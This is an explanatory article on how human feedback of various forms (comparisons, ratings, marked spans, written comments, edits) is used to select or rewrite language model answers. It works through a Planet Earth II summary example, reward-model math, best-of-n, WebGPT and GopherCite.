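# Using human feedback to correct and select language model answers

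## Drafts, human feedback and factual errors

A language model is a computer program that writes text one small piece at a time. It can give different answers to the same question, and some may be more accurate than others. Human feedback is any judgement a person gives on an answer, such as choosing the better of two, pointing out an error, or writing a correction. Developers use this feedback to select one of several answers or to have a faulty one rewritten, either during training or later, when a user is waiting for a reply. Much of the research deals with short summaries of news stories and forum posts, which people can check for errors against the original text.

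### Why one question yields many drafts

The small pieces are tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a question *x*, the model computes a probability for every possible first token. The program picks one, and the model then computes probabilities for the second token in light of the first. The probability of a whole answer *y* is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

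The developer decides how the program picks tokens. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback in text generation, distinguishes searching for the most likely sequence of tokens from sampling, which means drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Sampling makes answers differ from one run to the next. A setting called the temperature controls how often sampling departs from the most likely token, and at temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues got better summaries at temperature zero than at higher temperatures. Developers who sample several drafts may therefore start from worse drafts on average and rely on choosing a good one to make up for it.

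A draft is a model's answer that nobody has yet judged or corrected. Since every token depends on those before it, one badly sampled token can lead the rest of a draft into a mistake that another draft avoids. If each draft has probability *p* of containing no factual error, and errors occur independently across drafts, at least one of *n* drafts will be free of errors with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With *p* = 0.3, this is 76% for four drafts and 94% for eight. Assuming independence is optimistic, because the drafts all come from one model, and a mistake that the model makes almost every time is likely to appear in all eight. Choosing among the drafts can't fix such a mistake, so someone has to correct the text.

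### A summary that mentions *Planet Earth II*

A useful example is the BBC's 2017 news story *Planet Earth: Iguana chase scene was not faked*, about a famous wildlife scene in which racer snakes chase a baby iguana. Press reports had suggested that the film-makers combined shots of several iguanas to create the scene. The BBC replied that the snakes chased only one iguana and that the film-makers used the others for close-ups.

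In its one-sentence summary of this story, the summarising model Pegasus wrote that the BBC had "strongly refuted" claims of fakery about "the iguana v snakes scene in Planet Earth II". For *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, Liu, Deb and colleagues (2022) had an annotator, a person paid to judge text, check the sentence against the story.

The annotator found one error and explained it: "Planet Earth II was not mentioned in the source text." As evidence, the annotator selected the sentence in which a BBC spokeswoman rejects the charge and refers only to an "award-winning iguana v snakes sequence". The annotator asked for the information about *Planet Earth II* to be removed and left the name out of their own corrected summary.

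Yet the scene does come from *Planet Earth II*. BAFTA, the British film and television academy, gave it a prize under that title, and the BBC story mentions the series in its first sentence. The annotator evidently never saw that sentence, because the story came from XSum, a dataset of 226,711 BBC articles that Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) collected for *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* They removed the introductory sentence from each article and used it as the reference summary, the human-written text that a model should learn to imitate. The rest of the iguana story never names the series. Introductory sentences often contain facts that the rest of an article leaves out, so it is not surprising that a summarising model adds such facts too.

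Each form of feedback gives different information about the same draft. In a comparison, a person judges which of two answers is better. If an annotator prefers an invented rival, "The BBC has denied faking a scene in which snakes chase an iguana", that choice only ranks the rival above the draft. It gives at most one bit of information (a full ranking of four answers gives up to log₂ 24, about 4.6 bits), and it doesn't show whether the draft lost because of the unsupported name, its length or the clumsy "v". This ambiguity is a practical concern. Stiennon and colleagues found that differences in length explained about a third of the gap between a model trained on comparisons and one that only imitated human summaries. An annotator who likes to know which programme is under discussion might well prefer the draft, despite the unsupported name.

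Written feedback is a person's free-text statement of what is wrong with an answer or how to improve it. The annotator's explanation and instruction are both written feedback. Both locate the fault but leave the new wording open, and the explanation also gives a reason that would apply to any other summary with an unsupported name.

An edit is a corrected version that a person makes by changing the text directly. It gives the exact wording of the correction, but anyone who sees only the two versions has to guess the reason for the change by comparing them. It also gives only one wording when others would work. The story calls the series a "Sir David Attenborough-fronted programme", so the annotator could have replaced the name with that description and told the reader more.

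### Selecting and rewriting, in training and afterwards

A rewrite is a new version of a draft that a model produces, with or without written feedback; papers often call it a refinement. A candidate is one of several drafts or rewrites that a person or program chooses from. Selection can only return one of the candidates, so if every draft about the iguana mentions *Planet Earth II*, even a perfect judge will choose a summary that mentions it. Rewriting can produce a sentence that no draft contained, but it can also introduce mistakes into parts that were fine.

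The timing of feedback matters as much as whether it is used to select or correct an answer. A reader who wants one summary can choose the best of four candidates or tell the model to remove the unsupported name. Neither changes the model, which may well add an unsupported name to the next summary. During training, developers collect many such judgements and use them for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples. The model may then leave unsupported names out of summaries that nobody will check.

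Some systems combine the two. Developers can train a reward model on human judgements to score answers, then use it for best-of-*n*, which means producing *n* candidates and keeping the one with the highest score. People's earlier judgements thus still decide which answer the reader gets. Without such special training, developers can also select answers with a model judge, a language model that they ask which of two answers is better or whether an answer meets a criterion. *Bridging the Gap* also describes systems that store old feedback and retrieve it when a similar question comes in, which changes the answers without changing the model.

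This line of work began with comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues, at OpenAI, released 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They trained a reward model on such comparisons, then trained a summarising model to score highly on it. People preferred the summaries of their model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times the size that had only imitated human summaries. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022) thought each comparison conveyed too little, so they used written feedback in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*. With 100 pieces of feedback, they trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model, to write summaries that evaluators preferred to the human ones about half the time (51%, give or take 5 points). In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer,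 Campos and colleagues (2023) increased the number of samples to 5,000 and named the method Imitation learning from Language Feedback (ILF). ILF rewrites drafts using written feedback, chooses the best rewrite and fine-tunes the model on it. Meanwhile, Liu and colleagues had collected edits alongside written feedback and trained models to produce both. By 2025, researchers were training dedicated models to criticise and edit answers.

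### Unsupported claims and false claims

The annotator in the iguana case marked a true statement as a factual error, which was correct under the rules of the task. Those rules concern factual consistency, which means that the source document supports everything in the text. A factual error can be a claim that the source doesn't support or a claim that is false, and a claim can be one without being the other. The mention of "*Planet Earth II*" is true, but the story doesn't support it. The story fully supports the statement that the snakes chased only one iguana, but whether that statement is true depends on whether the BBC described its own filming accurately, which an annotator can't check from the story alone.

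In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) use "hallucination" for any part of a summary that the source does not support. A hallucination is intrinsic if it misrepresents something in the source, and extrinsic if it adds something the source lacks. A summary saying the BBC admitted that the snakes had chased several iguanas would contain an intrinsic error, because it contradicts the story. The name of the series is an extrinsic error, because the story does not give it. If the model had written "*Blue Planet II*" instead, the error would still be extrinsic, but the claim would also be false.

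Maynez and colleagues had three annotators assess five summaries of each of 500 XSum articles, four written by models and one by the journalist. More than 70% of the single-sentence summaries contained a hallucination. Most hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information that wasn't in the article, and over 90% of these additions were wrong. On those figures, *Planet Earth II* was an exception, and an annotator who struck out every addition would mostly have removed falsehoods. But the 90% figure is probably a poor guide to later systems, because the models dated from 2020 or earlier and those with extensive prior training on general text had the highest share of true additions.

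Researchers disagree about what to do when a summary adds a true fact that is not in the source. Maynez and colleagues would accept the addition if it makes for a better summary that is factual given the document and general background knowledge. Liu and colleagues require the source to support everything in the summary. Their rule is easier to apply because an annotator needs only the article, whereas checking a claim against the world takes research. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) grants that true additions could improve summaries and notes that little work had tried to evaluate them. The stricter standard is still in use. *Thomson* (2026), a paper on the continued training of large models, includes a test in which the model must judge whether each of 1,250 XSum summaries is faithful to its article or hallucinated.

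The stricter rule seems right for a summary of a contract or a medical record, where the reader relies only on the document. It is more debatable for a news story. Liu and colleagues cite the 2020 study as finding that about 76.9% of XSum's reference summaries contain something that the remaining article does not support, so the journalists' own sentences mostly fail the test. The rule also affects how to interpret any reported fall in errors, because taking out *Planet Earth II* raises the summary's factual consistency without removing a falsehood, and leaves the reader knowing less.

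### Three baselines

To measure what human feedback adds, a researcher needs to compare the corrected answer with a rewrite made without feedback. Suppose the model removes the name from its summary after an annotator's instruction. The new summary is more factually consistent than the first draft, but the model might have removed the name anyway if someone had simply asked it to try again. Only the improvement over the rewrite without feedback can be credited to what the annotator wrote.

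When a method also selects among candidates, the fair baseline is a candidate picked at random from the same set. If each candidate is clean with probability *p*, a random pick is also clean with probability *p*, however many candidates there are, so any higher rate is due to the selection method. In 2022, Scheurer and colleagues picked the rewrite whose text most resembled the written feedback, and the method appeared to work well. When they tried it again in 2023 on feedback from many different annotators, it did no better than picking at random.

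The 2022 study is a good example in one respect because it included all three baselines. The researchers generated 20 rewrites for each draft, and evaluators preferred the chosen rewrite to the first draft 67% of the time. The chosen rewrites addressed at least one point from the written feedback in 72% of cases, compared with 15% for rewrites made without feedback. So the model was using the feedback, and a second attempt alone would not have had the same effect. However, these figures measure preference and use of feedback, and a preferred summary may still contain a factual error.

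Unassisted output is what a model produces without human feedback on that particular answer, but the model may have been trained on human feedback earlier. The first drafts in the 2022 study came from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had already trained on human judgements. Liu and colleagues compared rewrites made with written feedback to rewrites made without it, but they had fine-tuned the model that produced the second group on human edits. The gap between the two groups measures the value of feedback on the answer at hand, excluding what the model had already learned from those edits.

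## What people are asked to supply

Developers can ask an annotator to choose between two answers, rate one answer, mark its faulty passages, explain in writing what is wrong with it, or correct it. Each of these tasks usually yields more information than the one before. According to *Bridging the Gap*, feedback in simple formats is easier to collect but carries less information. This trade-off seems weaker for long answers, because annotators spend much of their time reading, whatever the task.

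### Comparisons

For a comparison, the annotator reads the question, any source document and two answers, then picks the better answer. There are only two possible outcomes, which limits what anyone can learn from one choice. If an observer expects the first answer to win with probability *p*, seeing the choice gives the observer, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits.

When a person chooses between two answers, the expected information from the choice depends on *p*, the probability an observer gives to one of them being chosen. It is highest at *p* = 0.5, at one bit, because the observer has no idea which answer will be chosen. At *p* = 0.9 it is only 0.47 bits, because the choice is seldom a surprise.

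Identifying the one false sentence in a sixteen-sentence answer takes log₂ 16 = 4 bits. A single comparison between two answers provides at most one bit, even if the annotator considers only accuracy. In practice, other qualities also affect the choice, because one answer is rarely better in every respect, as CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*.

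Over thousands of comparisons, a reward model can still learn that answers with invented details tend to lose, but the pattern is weak when the answers are long. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on people's overall comparisons of paragraph-length answers. It predicted their choices 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A reward model that judged only which answer left out less information was right 70.9% of the time.

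People find these comparisons hard too. Researchers often report agreement between annotators as kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

An agreement score of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. CH-Wang and colleagues (2025) measured 0.47 among four annotators who compared the same long answers. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) reports 0.52 for 400 comparisons of replies to people with dementia, each judged by three raters. Both groups agreed well above chance but still disagreed often.

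### Ratings

An annotator who rates an answer gives it a number, often from 1 to 5. A five-point rating carries up to log₂ 5, or about 2.3, bits of information, and it can show that two answers are both bad, which a forced choice between them can't. Developers can also ask for separate ratings of several qualities. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset of 21,362 rated answers, annotators scored each answer for correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A low correctness score indicates that something in the answer is wrong, but not what or where.

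People use the same rating scale differently. In the aesthetic judgements that *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) analyses, one annotator's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65. Some gave the lowest or highest score 10% of the time, while others did so up to 81% of the time. The annotators agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs. That advantage may be smaller for ordinary questions to a language model. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports initial agreement (kappa) of 0.465 for helpfulness ratings. When Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons of the same answers for *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the initial kappa was only slightly higher, at 0.489.

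Ratings also miss small differences. When two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to choose among six grades of preference, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no option for a tie, so that they would look closely at minor differences.

They then trained reward models on each kind of data and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score. The model trained on helpfulness ratings scored 93.0%. A model trained on comparisons scored 91.5% when training used only which answer was preferred, and 92.7% when it also used how strongly. Training on ratings first and comparisons afterwards gave 93.7%. So the choice between ratings and comparisons made little difference for judging whole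 answers, and using both gave a small gain.

### Marked spans

Annotators can highlight a stretch of text, called a span, and label the problem. This shows where an answer goes wrong, which a comparison or a rating does not. Professional translators already do this under a standard called Multidimensional Quality Metrics, marking each error in a translation and recording its type and severity.

Wu and colleagues gave workers a question, some Wikipedia passages and a model's answer, and asked them to mark every error. They used three categories, each at a different level of detail:

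- irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, within parts of a sentence
- incorrect or unverifiable facts, sentence by sentence
- missing information, for the whole answer

As with the iguana summary, workers had to check facts only against the source text. Two workers marked each of 300 answers. They seldom chose exactly the same span, but 92% of the time they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error. Agreement was 83% for irrelevance and similar faults, and 85% for completeness. These are raw percentages, which are higher than kappa would be, especially when most sentences have no errors.

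The researchers trained one reward model per category and used all three to train T5-large, a small model that had learned from 1,000 human-written answers and had no earlier training on human feedback. Apart from a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point, the model's reward for an answer was

0.3 × (relevance scores) + 0.5 × (factual scores) + 0.3 × (completeness score).

Each part of a sentence received +1 or −1 for relevance, and each sentence received +1 or −1 for factual accuracy. The model therefore received a penalty at the sentence containing an error, whereas training on comparisons gives one score at the end of the answer.

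The factual reward model classified 74.9% of the starting model's sentences as free of factual errors. This rose to 78.1% after training on comparisons and 81.6% after training on spans. The comparison with span training is somewhat circular, because that training optimized for the same reward model's scores, and the reward model misjudged about one sentence in five. Human checks on 200 test questions are better evidence, and they also showed the fewest factual errors after span training. A model trained instead to imitate human-written answers to all the training questions made more factual errors, although such answers take longer to produce.

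The gain was less clear when people judged whole answers. Across 200 questions, they preferred the span-trained model's answer in 30.5% of cases and the comparison-trained model's in 24.5%, and rated the rest as ties. That is a difference of 12 answers, which could easily be chance.

Separate categories also reveal conflicts between goals. When the researchers left out the factual reward model, the share of sentences without factual errors on their development questions fell from 82.5% to 64.0%, while relevance improved. For a question about the cost of raising the wrecked cruise ship *Costa Concordia*, this version of the model produced the answer of about $2 billion, which in the passages is the cost of the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The false answer is short and directly addresses the question, so a reward for relevance alone would favour it.

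For each question, marking spans in one answer took about six minutes and cost $1.65, the same as comparing four answers in all six pairings, so the two tasks were not quite equivalent. In a closer test in 2025, CH-Wang and colleagues found that annotators needed 419 seconds to compare two long answers and 455 seconds, or 9% more, to also mark spans in both and tick reasons. On average, an annotator marked 4.7 disliked spans in each answer.

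Agreement on the exact spans and reasons was negligible. CH-Wang and colleagues argue that this isn't disagreement, since the annotators weren't asked to mark every fault and might have endorsed each other's marks. That seems reasonable, but it means that an unmarked sentence may still be wrong. Using spans to count factual errors requires asking annotators to mark every error, as Wu and colleagues did.

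Marking a passage doesn't show how to correct it, so CH-Wang and colleagues had the model itself, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrite the passages people disliked. They then trained it to prefer each improved version. In human evaluations, the trained model had an Elo score of 1,634, against 1,465 for the same model trained on ordinary comparisons. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means winning about 73% of the time. The model had already been instruction-trained before either method was applied. The evaluation covered general quality on 40 prompts, so it doesn't show how many factual errors training on the marked passages removed.

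### Written feedback

In a written comment, a person can describe a fault that no list of categories covers. In the 2023 data collection by Scheurer and colleagues, the same person supplied three forms of feedback on each Reddit post.

For each post, an OpenAI model fine-tuned to follow instructions wrote three summaries. The annotator first chose the better of two, then wrote a short comment about the most important shortcoming of the third and recorded whether it concerned coverage, accuracy, coherence or something else. The comment had to make sense to someone who had never seen those categories. Finally, the annotator wrote an ideal summary of at most 48 tokens.

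Limiting annotators to one shortcoming keeps comments simple but can hide factual errors. If a summary omits the main event and also gets someone's age wrong, the annotator will probably mention only the omission. Annotators could indicate on the form whether there was another important fault, but only with a yes or no. The comparisons can't be read as judgements of accuracy either, because the instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, and accuracy came third, after capturing the essence of the post and being clear.

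The researchers collected 5,000 training samples this way, plus smaller sets for development and testing. The data collection and human evaluations together cost about $40,000, or at most $8 per training sample. On selected comparisons, annotators agreed with the researchers 81.0% of the time and with each other 70.0% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.62 and 0.40. The figures don't measure whether two annotators would have written the same comment, which is harder to assess because differently worded comments can identify the same fault.

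The wording of a comment affects how a model can use it. In the 2022 study, the researchers wrote the feedback themselves, following instructions to say how to improve the summary. The later annotators had more freedom, and their comments varied more. "This misses the point of the post" and "Mention that she wants advice about her landlord" could describe the same fault, but only the second tells a model what content is missing.

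Such comments can be short. In *Help Me Write a Story* (2025), 64 annotators judged feedback on stories and added their own comments, which averaged 56.5 characters, roughly as long as the complaint about *Planet Earth II*. They spent a median of 82.3 seconds on each example. However, they were looking for weaknesses in stories, and checking a claim against a long document would take longer.

### Edits

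An edit shows both the correction and the words the editor left alone. Developers can train a model to produce the edited version, to prefer it to the draft, or to make similar corrections to other texts. The ideal summaries that Scheurer and colleagues collected can also be used to train a model to produce better text, but they are not edits, because the annotators were free to start again. Evaluators found that the human-written summaries fixed the main fault named in the written feedback only 74.0% of the time.

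Editing demands more knowledge than the other forms. An annotator can reject an answer with a wrong date, or mark the date as wrong, without knowing the right one, but an editor has to find the right date or delete the claim. CH-Wang and colleagues consider direct editing mentally demanding and difficult to scale, but this is more an argument for their method than a measurement, because their annotators didn't edit. The closest timing comes from the dataset that Wu and colleagues built on, whose creators needed about 15 minutes to write each answer from scratch, and correcting one phrase should take far less time.

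Because an edit doesn't include the reason for the change, a model may also learn the wrong lesson from it. If someone changes "The cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*" to "The total cost of the disaster", the model may mistake a factual correction for a change of style. A short written comment alongside the edit would prevent this.

### When annotators disagree

People don't reliably make the same choice when asked again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a small test in which ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer much better (73.9%) than when they had called it slightly better (58.6%). The comparisons concerned how a model should use what it remembers about a user, which is partly a matter of taste.

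Suppose that one of two answers is better, and that each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability *e*. Two annotators then agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². The 70.0% agreement in the data of Scheurer and colleagues would imply that *e* is about 0.184, so nearly one label in five would be wrong. If either answer is equally likely to be the better one, each label provides 1 − H(0.184), or about 0.31 bits of information, where H is the binary entropy, instead of the one bit an error-free label would provide. A reward model trained on such noisy labels needs more comparisons to learn the same preference than one trained on error-free labels.

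Wang and colleagues found that reward models trained on several older datasets chose correctly no more than 60% of the time on RewardBench's harder conversations, while one trained on HelpSteer2 exceeded 80%. They attribute the difference to label quality, although the datasets also contain different questions and answers.

The simplest remedy is a majority vote. With *e* = 0.184, three annotators would choose the wrong answer about 9% of the time and five about 5%. Votes can also account for each annotator's reliability. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) uses a statistical model that estimates each annotator's pattern of errors and leaves the label uncertain where good annotators disagree. If errors are independent, the best weight for the vote of an annotator with error rate *e* is log((1 − e)/e). One annotator who errs 10% of the time then outweighs five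 who each err 40% of the time.

Developers can also discard doubtful labels. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgements per pair, on a scale from −3 to 3, and kept the three that were closest together. If the judgements were −3, −1, 2 and 3, they would keep −1, 2 and 3, then drop the pair because those three were still more than two points apart. They removed 10% of pairs for this reason, and kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843. It reached 0.878 after they also excluded pairs whose average rounded to zero. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 for the larger HelpSteer3 dataset, which used similar rules.

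Part of that rise is automatic, since deleting the judgements that disagree most always makes the rest agree more. The rise doesn't show that the remaining labels are more often correct. The filter may also remove useful comparisons. For example, annotators may split between a fluent answer with one false claim and a clumsy answer with none because only some of them noticed the error.

Much of the disagreement between annotators is systematic. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) traces most of it to vague requests and to differences in the style of the answers. If half the readers want a brief reply and half want a detailed one, a vote only shows which group had more annotators. Asking a narrower question, such as whether the passages support a particular sentence, helps more. That question has a right answer, so extra votes can bring the result closer to it, provided that most annotators don't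 make the same mistake.

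## Picking the best draft with a model of human preferences

A developer who samples 64 drafts can find the best one through a knock-out contest, in which people choose the better of two drafts 63 times. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) paid people to compare researched answers, and each comparison took about ten minutes. At that speed, picking the best draft for one question would take ten and a half hours. Developers therefore train a reward model on comparisons that people have already made and use it to score the new drafts.

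### Turning comparisons into scores

Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every answer a score *r* and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b)))

Two drafts with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring draft's probability to 73%, two points to 88% and three points to 95%. The difference in scores is the logarithm of the odds, ln(P / (1 − P)), where P is that draft's probability of being preferred.

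To build the reward model, developers usually take a trained language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then adjust its parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, the training loss is

loss = −ln P(preferred answer beats the other)

which is near zero when the model confidently predicted the annotator's choice and large when it confidently predicted the opposite.

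Suppose a half-trained reward model scores the iguana summary that names *Planet Earth II* at 0.7 and a rival without the name at 0.2, and the annotator prefers the rival. The model gave that choice a probability of 1 / (1 + e^0.5) = 0.38, so the loss is 0.97. Training raises the rival's score and lowers the other's, each in proportion to the probability the model gave to the wrong outcome, here 0.62. If a step changed each score by exactly 0.62, the rival would score 0.82 and the other summary 0.08. The predicted probability of the annotator's choice would rise to 0.68 and the loss would fall to 0.39.

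Training changes the model's parameters rather than individual scores, so one comparison also shifts the scores of other answers. This lets a reward model score drafts that no person has seen. When annotators disagree about a pair, the scores settle at a compromise. If seven in ten prefer the rival, the loss is lowest when the rival scores ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, points higher. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each answer, which pulls the two scores together.

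The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding five points to every score doesn't change its predictions. A score of 3 therefore doesn't mean that an answer is accurate, or even good. The formula also assumes that a single score for each answer can account for people's preferences. If people favour *a* over *b* by 2 to 1 and *b* over *c* by 3 to 1, the formula implies that they favour *a* over *c* by 6 to 1. People who judge one pair on accuracy and the next on style can easily depart from this pattern, and then no set of scores reproduces all their choices.

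### How far best-of-*n* moves the answers

Best-of-*n*, also called rejection sampling or reranking, keeps the highest-scoring of *n* drafts. It changes the probability distribution of the answers users see without changing the language model itself.

Researchers measure the size of that change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For every answer that the new procedure might return, take the logarithm of its new probability divided by its old one, then average over the answers that the new procedure returns. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. For best-of-*n* the result is

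KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

or about 0.64 nats at *n* = 4 and 3.17 at *n* = 64.

The derivation starts by giving each possible draft a rank *u* between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a randomly sampled draft scores lower. The best of *n* drafts has a rank below *u* only if all *n* do, which happens with probability uⁿ. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of a draft at rank *u* by the derivative of uⁿ, which is n × uⁿ⁻¹. The average of ln *u* for the winning draft is −1/n, so the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹) is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Because *u* is at most 1, best-of-64 can make a particular draft at most 64 times as likely.

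The formula is an upper bound because this calculation treats every draft as distinct and allows no ties. In practice, a model can produce the same text twice. Each distinct text then covers a range of ranks, and its probability changes by the average of the multipliers over that range. Averaging smooths out differences between the multipliers, so it can only lower the divergence. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, best-of-4 returns the better one unless all four drafts are the worse one, so the better answer's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.9375. The divergence is 0.46 nats, compared with 0.64 from the formula, and it can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however many drafts there are. For paragraph-length answers, exact repeats are rare and the formula is close to exact.

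### Two drafts and an imperfect selector

An example shows how much the quality of the selector matters. Suppose the program samples two drafts, each with an independent 30% chance of being accurate. Both are accurate 9% of the time, exactly one is accurate 42% of the time, and neither is accurate 49% of the time. A perfect selector returns an accurate answer whenever there is one, so it succeeds 51% of the time.

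Now suppose the selector picks the accurate draft 70% of the time when exactly one is accurate. It succeeds with probability 0.09 + 0.42 × 0.7 = 0.384, compared with 0.3 for a random pick. That is a gain of 0.084 out of a possible 0.21, or 40%. If the selector prefers fluent drafts and picks the accurate one only 40% of the time, its probability of success falls to 0.258, which is worse than a random pick.

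The other limit is the 49% of cases with no accurate draft, where the selector makes no difference. More drafts would shrink that share if errors were independent, but a model's errors tend to concentrate on particular questions. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time on 40% of questions and never right on the rest. A single draft is still accurate with probability 0.3, but a perfect selector choosing between two drafts is now right with probability 0.375 instead of 0.51, and adding more drafts can't raise that above 0.4.

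Picking the best draft can't supply a fact that every draft lacks. To add it, someone has to rewrite the answer, or the model has to draw on other material when it writes its drafts. Two early systems gave the model a search engine so that it could do the latter.

### WebGPT

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser. The model could search with Bing, follow links, scroll, and save quotations from a page. It then wrote an answer of about a paragraph from the saved quotations. Most of the questions came from ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They first trained the model to imitate about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser.

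The researchers then collected about 21,500 comparisons of the model's answers and trained reward models on some 16,000 of them. They hired 56 contractors, most with university degrees, but five of them supplied about half of the data. To compare two answers, a contractor could rate how trustworthy the sources were and mark how well the quotations supported each claim, before giving an overall judgement. The instructions listed unsupported information as the first thing to consider. The researchers used only the overall judgements for training, because adding the other ratings had not made the reward model significantly more accurate. Contractors agreed with each other 73% of the time.

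The quotations made a difficult task manageable by letting contractors check each claim against a short passage. Nakano and colleagues told them not to worry about independent research and to accept a claim if it was common knowledge or supported by a reliable reference.

The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, used best-of-64. People preferred its answers to single drafts from the same model 68% of the time, a lead of about 0.75 points on the Bradley–Terry scale. The model had been trained to imitate human demonstrations but not on comparisons. People also preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answers 69% of the time. Smaller models used best-of-4 and best-of-16, because the researchers found that selection was a good use of computing power only up to a point.

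The evidence on accuracy is more limited. Contractors rated the best-of-64 answers about as factually accurate as the demonstrators' answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, 75% of the answers were true, and 54% were both true and informative. Every version of WebGPT beat every version of GPT-3 on both measures, but GPT-3 had neither a browser nor the demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from selection. Nakano and colleagues also didn't directly test whether WebGPT invented fewer facts, because contractors found subtle inventions hard to spot.

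### GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite gives cleaner evidence on selection. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a 280-billion-parameter model to answer a question and support the answer with one quotation. The program restricted the model's choice of tokens while it was quoting, so every quotation matched its source word for word. For each question, the system took the top results from Google Search and showed the model one document at a time, cycling through them until it had enough drafts, so different drafts could contain facts from different pages.

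Raters saw an answer with its quotation and judged whether the answer was plausible, meaning a sensible reply to the question, and whether it was supported. An answer was supported if the quotation was enough to convince the rater that the whole answer was true. For example, when asked for the date on which the pubs ran dry in the poem *9-3*, the model answered "Saturday 17th March, 1977" and quoted lines from the poem that describe the match and the pubs but give no date, so a rater could reject the answer without looking anything up.

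Raters also said which of two answers they preferred. The training data came only from people who had matched the researchers' preferences on 85% of test cases. The reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict both the preferences and whether each answer was plausible and supported. Like the raters, it was given the quotation but not the rest of the document.

Three people rated each test answer, and the researchers took the majority view. The results below give the share of answers that were both plausible and supported, for 115 short factual questions from Google searches and 121 longer questions from ELI5. The fine-tuned model had learned from answers that raters approved. The researchers also trained the other model with reinforcement learning, which pushes a model towards answers that the reward model scores highly.

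| Model and method | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model, one draft | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Fine-tuned model, best-of-64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, one draft | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| After reinforcement learning, best-of-*n* | 74.8% (*n* = 64) | 66.9% (*n* = 16) |

The margins of error are six to eight points either way, so the gap between 80.0% and 74.8% could be chance. The rise from 50.4% to 80.0% is too large to be chance. Both figures come from the same model, the first with one draft and the second with the best of 64, so the rise almost entirely reflects selection. If drafts had failed independently, practically every set of 64 would have contained a good answer. The remaining 20% must come from questions on which the drafts failed together, from mistakes by the reward model, or from strict raters. Strict raters may account for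 much of it, since they approved only 83.5% of the reference answers and passages that people had picked from Wikipedia.

Reinforcement learning helped more when the system produced a single draft than when it selected from many. Nakano and colleagues found the same with WebGPT. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning makes a model's drafts more alike, which leaves less variety to select from.

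An answer can also be supported by a quotation and still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters judged 59.3% of GopherCite's best-of-16 answers to be plausible and supported, but only 22.4% were true. The original Gopher model, which gave no quotations, was truthful 31.0% of the time, partly because it gave more noncommittal answers. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered "burn them" and quoted a summary of *Fahrenheit 451*.

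The raters' written comments suggest that they knew such claims weren't literally true. But the format made the true answer hard to give, because few web pages state that an energy drink does not make people grow wings. So a reward model trained on support pushes the system to agree with whatever page it found. This makes its answers accurate when the page is reliable, but some pages weren't, because the system passed search results to the model without checking their quality.

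### Declining to answer

A selector can also reject every draft. Menick and colleagues set a threshold on the reward model's score, and the system replied "I don't know" whenever its best draft scored below it. When the system attempted 70% of the short factual questions, just over 90% of its answers were plausible and supported. Attempting only 70% of the ELI5 questions raised the figure from 67% to just over 80%. The reward model's score was a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

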